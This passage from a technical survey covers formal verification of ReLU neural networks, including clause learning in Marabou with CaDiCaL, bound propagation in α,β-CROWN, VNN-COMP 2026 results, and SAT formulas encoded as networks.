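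Some bounds follow from a ReLU but not from any linear combination of the equations. For example, if f is at most 5 and b is at most 7, the ReLU implies that b is also at most 5. Marabou stores a separate proof for each such step. When a certificate relies on one of these bounds, the algorithm collects the phases used in its stored proof. The whole procedure takes little time compared with solving the repeated linear programs of elastic filtering.

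### CaDiCaL and Marabou

Isac and colleagues connected the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou through IPASIR-UP, a general interface between SAT solvers and theory solvers. CaDiCaL notifies Marabou when it assigns a phase, makes a decision or backtracks, and Marabou restores its earlier bounds after each backtrack. CaDiCaL also queries Marabou for phases that follow from the current ones, for a suggested next split, and for the clause that explains a conflict or an inferred phase.

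CaDiCaL starts with no information about the network except that each neuron is active or inactive. Every useful clause comes from Marabou or from combining Marabou's clauses. Any counterexample satisfies all of these clauses, so the search can end as soon as Marabou finds one, even if many neurons have no assigned phase.

CaDiCaL also supports restarts and VSIDS, two standard SAT solving techniques. VSIDS is a heuristic that favors splitting on neurons that appear often in recent clauses.

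### How much the clauses gained

The baseline was a version of Marabou without clause learning. Isac and colleagues also turned off parallel search and symbolic bound propagation, because Marabou could not yet produce proofs for them. The comparison is therefore a fair test of clause learning, but neither version was as fast as the best available verifier.

In one experiment, they ran 2,340 queries about a robot's navigation network. Every configuration solved all of them.

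| Source of the clauses | Average time, 214 unsat queries | Average time, 2,126 sat queries |
|---|---|---|
| No clause learning | 8.29 s | 0.054 s |
| All current phases | 3.18 s | 0.094 s |
| Gurobi | 3.09 s | 0.091 s |
| Farkas certificates | 2.34 s | 0.066 s |

On unsat queries, the full method was 3.5 times faster than the baseline. Most of this speedup appeared even when the clauses just listed all the current phases. Such clauses prune little by themselves, so this part of the speedup probably came mainly from the restarts and the new splitting heuristic, which all three versions with clause learning used. Certificates made the method about 1.4 times faster again.

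Gurobi can reduce a contradiction to a minimal set of constraints, but this was slower than using certificates. That version also used Gurobi in place of Marabou's own linear solver, so the difference in speed may not come from the clauses alone.

The other comparison with this baseline used 180 ACAS Xu queries, each with a 30-hour limit on one processor. The averages cover the queries that every configuration solved.

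| Configuration | Solved | Average time, sat | Average time, unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause learning | 175 | 1,114 s | 8,432 s |
| Certificates | 180 | 541 s | 3,246 s |
| Certificates, with extra shortening | 180 | 540 s | 3,540 s |
| Certificates, VSIDS and restarts | 180 | 465 s | 2,806 s |

Certificates made the search about 2.6 times faster without VSIDS and restarts, and adding both saved another 14%. No run used clauses that list all the phases, so the effect of short explanations is unclear here. Shortening the clauses further made unsat queries 9% slower because it took more time than it saved.

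Even the best configuration averaged 37 minutes per query. In the 2026 competition, three branch-and-bound tools answered every ACAS Xu query within the 116-second limit. Clause learning made a verifier with fairly weak bounds much faster, but we can't infer from this how much it would help one with strong bounds. General SMT solvers do even worse. In preliminary runs for the paper's 2026 revision, which names the verifier PICID, cvc5 solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours.

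In the evaluation of PICID, more than 99% of the proofs passed a separate check, and one answer was unsound. Rounding errors can also make a check fail, so a failed check does not prove that an answer is wrong.

### Properties about the neurons themselves

A SAT solver should be more useful when the query itself contains a lot of Boolean logic. Isac and colleagues tested this with neural activation patterns, which are lists of neurons with a required phase for each. Such a pattern may be typical of pictures of one digit. One possible query is whether the network can give a label other than 0 to an input that matches a pattern for 0 but not a pattern for 1.

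Such a query is easy to express when each phase already has a Boolean variable. The pattern for 0 fixes some of the variables, and "does not match the pattern for 1" is a single clause requiring at least one neuron to deviate from that pattern. NeuralSAT, by contrast, needed a modified network that exposed the hidden neurons as outputs. As far as Isac and colleagues knew, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT could not handle such queries.

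This time the comparison included the fully optimized version of Marabou. On 235 queries with a single pattern, both NeuralSAT and Marabou did better than the new method. On 912 queries with two patterns and 1,020 with three, the new method improved considerably. NeuralSAT was also fast on these, but only because it runs a quick search for counterexamples before its main search. With that quick search turned off, NeuralSAT ran out of time or memory on every query.

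Every two- or three-pattern query that any tool solved was sat. To get unsat queries, Isac and colleagues repeated the three-pattern test with narrower input ranges. Optimized Marabou was now the fastest. NeuralSAT solved most queries quickly but took much longer than the new method on the hardest ones. Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou benefited from its symbolic bounds, which become more effective as the input ranges shrink. If so, strong bounds helped more than learned clauses here, even though the queries included Boolean logic.

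### Reusing clauses in later queries

Verification often involves a series of similar queries. To find how much an image can change without changing its label, for example, one can test a radius of 0.1, then 0.05 if that fails, and so on. Verifiers normally solve each query without reusing work from earlier ones.

Elsaleh and colleagues keep the learned clauses when the new query is a special case of the old one, that is, when its allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are subsets of the earlier ones. Every input within 0.05 of the picture is also within 0.1, so phases that cannot occur together in a solution for 0.1 cannot for 0.05 either. A clause learned at 0.1 may be false at 0.2, so as the search moves up and down, each query reuses clauses only from earlier queries with a larger radius.

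One implementation adds clause learning to Marabou's branch-and-bound search and uses CaDiCaL to check the stored clauses at each subcase. The clauses are not minimal and may repeat every decision, but they can still help because the search for a new query returns to regions where the earlier search failed.

Several long clauses together can also rule out a larger subcase. Suppose the old query failed with A, B and C active, and failed again with A and B active and C inactive. The two resulting clauses imply that A and B cannot both be active. When the new query makes both active, CaDiCaL can close the subcase without splitting on C. It can likewise skip a large part of the search tree if the search for the old query finished all of it.

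| | Robustness radius | Input splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 491 |
| Solved without reuse | 160 | 489 |
| Solved with reuse | 185 | 491 |
| Average time without reuse | 315.6 s | 84.1 s |
| Average time with reuse | 233.5 s | 43.9 s |
| Clauses recorded per task | 107.4 | 7.9 |
| Subcases closed or phases inferred per task | 8.2 | 1.7 |

The robustness tasks used images of digits, and reusing clauses made them 1.35 times faster. The input-splitting tasks came from training a network that certifies the safety of a spacecraft's docking controller. If a query did not finish within its time limit, the tool split the input range in two and passed the clauses on to both halves. Reusing clauses made these tasks 1.92 times faster on average. The average excludes 189 queries that needed no splitting, but they took so little time that including them would barely change it.

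It is surprising that fewer than two inferences per task could nearly halve the time. This may be because closing one subcase near the top of the search tree can save a great deal of work. The implementation also avoids re-encoding the network for each query, which could account for part of the gain if the baseline did not do the same.

Reusing clauses helped much less when explaining a traffic-sign classifier's answer by finding a small set of pixels that guarantees it. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced clauses that a later query could use. On those images, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2, although the method reached small explanations somewhat sooner.

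### When most of the logic lies outside the network

In planning, a network may describe only one part of a larger problem. *A Lazy Approach to Neural Numerical Planning with Control Parameters* (Heesch, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) considers plans whose actions have adjustable settings, such as how much energy a drone adds when it recharges. A neural network predicts the effect of each of these actions, and the planner has to choose the actions, their order and their settings.

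An earlier planner, RAINER, is eager because it encodes the network's exact arithmetic in the SMT formula before the search. The Lazy Neural Planner leaves the network out of this formula. For each action, it gives the SMT solver Z3 only a list of the variables the action can change and the smallest and largest changes seen in the training data. Z3 then finds an abstract plan, which specifies the state before and after every action.

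The planner then holds the two states fixed and uses gradient descent to look for settings that take the network from one to the other. If it finds such settings for every action, and the small remaining errors do not break the plan, it stops. Otherwise, it adds clauses that exclude the failed plan and queries Z3 for another.

Heesch and colleagues tried both planners on twelve problems from four domains, once with ReLU networks and once with sigmoid networks. The lazy planner solved every problem in 5 to 16 seconds. RAINER solved none, running out of memory on three and reaching the time limit of 648,000 seconds (seven and a half days) on the rest.

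The lazy planner's clauses exclude only the exact values in the failed plan, so the next plan could differ by a tiny amount and fail for the same reason. The planner still succeeds because the rough description of each action usually leads Z3 to a workable plan early on. Without that description, finding a five-action plan for a metal-processing plant took 4,754 seconds instead of 5.6, and the longest plans in two domains timed out. Specifying which variables each action can change was enough to prevent this, and adding the ranges made almost no further difference.

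The two planners also solve slightly different problems. RAINER's encoding is exact, so in principle it can prove that no plan of a given length exists. The lazy planner runs the network but never verifies it. Gradient descent may miss suitable settings that exist, and the ranges from the training data may exclude effects that the network can produce. Heesch and colleagues also allowed larger errors and loosened the limits on the settings for these tests.

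A closer comparison would keep the lazy design but replace gradient descent with a verifier such as Marabou for the ReLU networks. Only the settings would be free in each query, so the queries might well be easy. A failed query would then prove that the action cannot connect the two states, and its certificate might show which other states to exclude.

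## Bound propagation without a SAT solver, and Boolean puzzles posed as networks

The most successful ReLU verifier, α,β-CROWN, does not use a SAT solver. It relies on bound propagation and branch and bound, and does most of this work on a graphics processor (GPU). A team at the University of Illinois leads its development. It won the yearly competition in 2025 and 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

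### Bounds with adjustable slopes

The small network from Duong and colleagues shows how these bounds work. Its inputs are x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and the query is whether x₅ can exceed 0:

- x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

An upper bound on x₅ needs an upper bound on x₄ and a lower bound on x₃. The weighted sum of x₄ lies between −4 and 2, so the upper edge of its triangle gives x₄ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 3)/3. For x₃, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph of the ReLU, so x₃ is at least α times its weighted sum. Substituting both gives

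x₅ ≤ (1/3 + α/2)·x₁ + (1/3 − α/2)·x₂ − α.

The right side is linear in the inputs, so it reaches its maximum when each input is at whichever end of its range makes the expression larger.

| Slope α | Upper bound on x₅ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 |

At α = 2/3 the bound settles the query without a split, whereas the CDCL(T) search in the first section needed a decision and a learned clause. The bound is still loose, since the true maximum is −0.5. A numerical search for α might stop just short of 2/3 and leave a bound slightly above 0, and one split would then finish the proof. α,β-CROWN gives undecided neurons their own slopes and optimizes those slopes together by gradient ascent.

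The β in the name refers to how the tool uses splits. If a split makes x₄ active, then x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 throughout that subcase. Based on the input ranges alone, the weighted sum of x₃ can be as low as −0.5. But subtracting β·(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the sum in this subcase, so any lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the sum. With β = 1/2, the result is 1.5 − x₁, which is at least 0.5, so x₃ must be active. NeuralSAT reaches the same conclusion by calling a linear solver. β-CROWN gives each split its own multiplier and also tunes the multipliers by gradient, so it needs no linear program.

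In 2025 the developers added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a subcase that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. They say it can more than halve the running time on Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

None of this changes which choices the search has to make. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, point out that SMT-based verifiers, integer programming and branch and bound all make a two-way choice for each undecided ReLU. Some of these choices are unnecessary. In the example, x₃ enters x₅ with a negative weight, so a linear program that maximizes x₅ pushes x₃ down until it lies on the graph of the ReLU, and only x₄ could need a split. Skipping the unnecessary splits removes about half the choices in the last hidden layer. Xu and colleagues' verifier treats each layer in turn as if it were the last.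 Its timeout rate was up to 40% lower than that of β-CROWN, the 2021 method on which α,β-CROWN builds.

### Batches against clauses

Computing these bounds consists mostly of multiplying by the network's weight matrices. Every subcase uses the same weights and differs only in its phases, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can bound a large batch of subcases in one pass. Clause learning is sequential, with each failure guiding the next step of the search, so subcases in the same batch cannot benefit from each other's clauses. Unit propagation also accesses memory irregularly as it moves from clause to clause, which suits a CPU better than a GPU.

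A search tree with ten splits on every path has 1,024 subcases at the bottom. Suppose that making neurons A and C active is enough to rule out a violation, but the search splits on them last. A clause-learning solver that discovers this at its first conflict can skip the other 255 subcases in which both are active. A batched solver bounds all 256, but if the whole tree fits into one batch, the wasted work takes hardly any extra time. With 40 splits on every path, the same clause would remove about 275 billion subcases, too many for batching on any GPU to compensate. So batching competes well with clauses as long as the bounds keep the tree fairly small.

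α,β-CROWN also includes a method that recovers part of what clauses offer. BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues published in 2024, turns finished branches into cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some fractional ones violate. Let d be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If a branch closes with A and B active and C inactive, the cut is

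d_A + d_B − d_C ≤ 1.

For integer values, this is the clause "A is inactive, or B is inactive, or C is active". Because it repeats every decision, it is useless in the rest of the same tree. BICCOS therefore drops splits that seem to have contributed little and checks that the bounds still close the subcase without them. It also grows several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, so that a cut from one tree can help in another. NeuralSAT's restarts have a similar purpose.

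A cut can help earlier than a clause. Suppose the outputs of A and C can each reach 1, so that the relaxation limits each output to its d and their sum can reach 2. The cut d_A + d_C ≤ 1 lowers the limit on the sum to 1 even while both phases are open, whereas unit propagation cannot use the corresponding clause until one of the phases is set. However, unlike CDCL, which combines clauses to derive new ones, BICCOS does not derive new cuts by combining existing ones.

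### The 2026 results

A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an unanswered query scores 0. Speed does not matter as long as the tool finishes in time. The organizers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, count negative totals as 0, and add up the scores. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties |
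|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |

NeuralSAT, the only one of these four built around CDCL, proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it because of penalties for wrong answers. It received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about small networks that classify sentences. It answered 963 of the queries correctly but still scored 0 on the benchmark. The other eight penalties came from SoundnessBench, whose designers plant hard-to-find counterexamples, and all eight were on queries that have a counterexample. Without penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,860 and PyRAT about 1,810.

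The published results put wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples into one category, so the 94 penalties need not all be false proofs. A rule change may explain some of them. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small tolerance, but in 2026 the input had to satisfy them exactly. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit for NeuralSAT, so if both entries are accurate, the same code faced a stricter check. Another verifier, nnenum, received 54 penalties on safeNLP, so something about that benchmark, such as rounding at the edge of the allowed inputs, may have affected both tools.

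NeuralSAT had come second in 2025 with the same code, so its drop to fourth is weak evidence about clause learning. Vibecheck was new, and PyRAT had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

The ranking has other features that hide the effect of architecture:

- Many queries need no search. SuperSimple, a baseline that looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without ever splitting, correctly answered 1,551 queries, or 46% of the total. Neither batching nor clause learning matters on these.
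- Every benchmark has the same weight, so the 12 queries about safety certificates for controllers count as much as the 1,080 on sentences.
- Some gaps have little to do with the search. NeuralSAT has no result on a benchmark about the stability of a controller, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries on a network with 275 parameters.

Three image benchmarks are a better test of the search, because their designers removed or limited the easy queries. On the 460 queries in these benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved 293 properties and NeuralSAT proved 220. The comparison is still uneven, because α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed two of the three benchmarks and NeuralSAT runs without tuning for particular benchmarks. Switching clause learning on and off within one tool, as Isac and colleagues did with Marabou, isolates its effect far better than ranking whole tools does.

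### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation with adjustable slopes, two ways of representing sets of values, integer programming, and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU that its developers describe as "maybe new". It received no penalties and scored highest on SoundnessBench, answering 53 of 60 queries correctly.

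A strong reason to encode a network as clauses has been that mature SAT solvers already exist, while a specialised solver takes years to build. α,β-CROWN, for example, rests on a series of papers that goes back to 2018. If two people with a coding agent can nearly match it in two months, the effort of writing a specialised solver is a much weaker argument for an eager encoding.

But the conditions were favorable. The main techniques were already published, and Vibecheck uses the commercial solver Gurobi for some of its work. Bak had written nnenum and helps organize the competition, so he knew the field well. A coding agent could also test its changes on public benchmarks from years of the competition. Someone building a solver for a new kind of network would have to create such tests first, which could take longer than writing the code. A record without penalties is evidence from testing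 but doesn't guarantee that a solver is correct, so checkable proofs become more valuable as people write less of the code themselves.

### SAT formulas disguised as networks

One of the 24 benchmarks, SAT ReLU, encodes each of 100 Boolean formulas as a ReLU network, the reverse of the usual translation. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated the formulas at random, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, to catch bugs in verifiers by comparing their results with answers known in advance. Each formula has three literals per clause, between 2 and 100 variables, and between one and five clauses per variable.

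For v variables and c clauses, each network has one input between 0 and 1 per variable, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. The design is inspired by gadgets that Katz and colleagues used to prove that verification is NP-complete. The following construction matches the published size.

Take the clause "x₁, or not x₂, or x₃". When the inputs are 0 or 1, it has x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ true literals. One neuron can detect a violation:

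t = ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

Each clause has a neuron that outputs 1 if all three literals are false and 0 otherwise. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, so y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.

The network also has to reject inputs such as 0.5. Two neurons per variable are enough for this:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This expression rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it is 0 only at the two ends. The second output, y₂, is the sum of this expression over all variables, and the query requires y₂ ≤ 0. A counterexample to the network property is then a satisfying assignment of the formula.

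Bounds alone do not help on this network. If every input is 0.5, the literal values in each clause with three different variables add up to 1.5, so y₁ = 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Only y₂ rules this input out, and under the relaxation it no longer does. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(2x − 1) to be as large as x, so the expression above can be x − x = 0.

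Splitting on the sign of 2x − 1 makes x Boolean again. If 2x − 1 is at least 0, the expression equals 1 − x, so y₂ ≤ 0 forces x to be 1. The other subcase forces x to be 0, so each split is a Boolean decision. Once two literals of a clause are false, the clause's neuron forces the remaining literal to be true, which is unit propagation. A linear program cannot detect any contradiction that unit propagation misses, because if every unsatisfied clause still has at least two open literals, setting all open variables to 0.5 satisfies the relaxed constraints. On these networks, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses linear programs is in effect an old-fashioned SAT solver without clause learning that performs unit propagation with real arithmetic.

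| Tool | Proved, out of 50 unsat | Found, out of 50 sat | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 each | 50 each | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 each | 50 each | 0 |

NNV and n2v found every satisfying assignment but could not prove any of the unsatisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. Both are reachability tools, which compute the set of values each layer can produce and compare the final set with the property. For a formula with v variables, the neurons that test whether an input is 0 or 1 cut the input space into 2ᵛ nonempty pieces. An exact computation that considers the output condition only at the end has to build all of them, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. Branch and bound checks the output condition after every split and can discard many pieces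 at once.

SuperSimple's 31 proofs are suspicious. It never splits, and without splits its bounds should not be able to refute such formulas, except perhaps very small ones in which a clause repeats a variable. The minimum of y₂ is exactly 0, so a rounding error that lifts the computed lower bound slightly above 0 would make every formula look unsatisfiable. This could explain both the 31 correct answers and some of the 14 penalties. It also exposes a weakness in the benchmark, since a tool that finds all 50 satisfying assignments and answers "unsat" whenever its search fails would get full marks without proving anything. Requiring proofs for unsat answers, which is the organizers' long-term aim, would fix this.

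Clause learning gave no visible advantage, even though the problems are purely Boolean. Of the four tools with perfect scores, only NeuralSAT is built around CDCL. It took 10.5 to 11 seconds on every unsatisfiable formula, regardless of size, so most of that time probably went into fixed preliminary steps. α,β-CROWN typically took less than a second.

The formulas are too small to need it. The largest network has about 35,000 parameters, which leaves room for only about 140 clauses if there are 100 variables. Random formulas usually become unsatisfiable only above about 4.3 clauses per variable, so formulas with so few clauses are almost always satisfiable, and the unsatisfiable ones probably have no more than about 75 variables. The competition did not run a SAT solver on the original clauses, but a modern one normally solves random formulas of this size in milliseconds on one processor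 core, and can produce a proof. The fastest verifiers were probably about a hundred times slower, even with a GPU. They have to recover the clauses from a weight matrix in which nearly all entries are zero, and startup time unrelated to the search accounts for part of the difference. A series of hard random formulas with 200 to 400 variables would better test whether clause learning helps a network verifier when the problem is entirely logical.

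### Arithmetic problems as network queries

Networks can also encode problems that are hard for SMT solvers. *Neural network based method for solving SMT problems* (Lu, 2025) translates formulas in nonlinear real arithmetic, where variables may be multiplied together, into network queries for α,β-CROWN, in order to use the verifier's bounds and parallel search on problems outside machine learning. In a sense this is eager encoding with a network verifier in place of the SAT solver.

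For example, one could ask whether two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 can satisfy both x² + y² ≤ 1 and xy ≥ 0.6. A network can compute x² + y² and xy as its two outputs. The verifier then splits the square of possible inputs into smaller squares until the bounds show that each one violates at least one condition. The answer is unsat, because xy is at most 0.5 when x² + y² ≤ 1.

If the second condition is xy ≥ 0.5, the only solution is x = y = 1/√2. No floating-point number represents this value exactly, and splitting never excludes the small square around the solution, so a numerical verifier can neither confirm a solution nor rule one out. Exact SMT methods for polynomials can represent such numbers and return "sat". Lu demonstrates soundness and feasibility on illustrative case studies and analyzes accuracy and the quality of the approximation. The case studies support the translation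 as a workable idea, but larger comparisons with established SMT solvers are needed to determine where it is faster.
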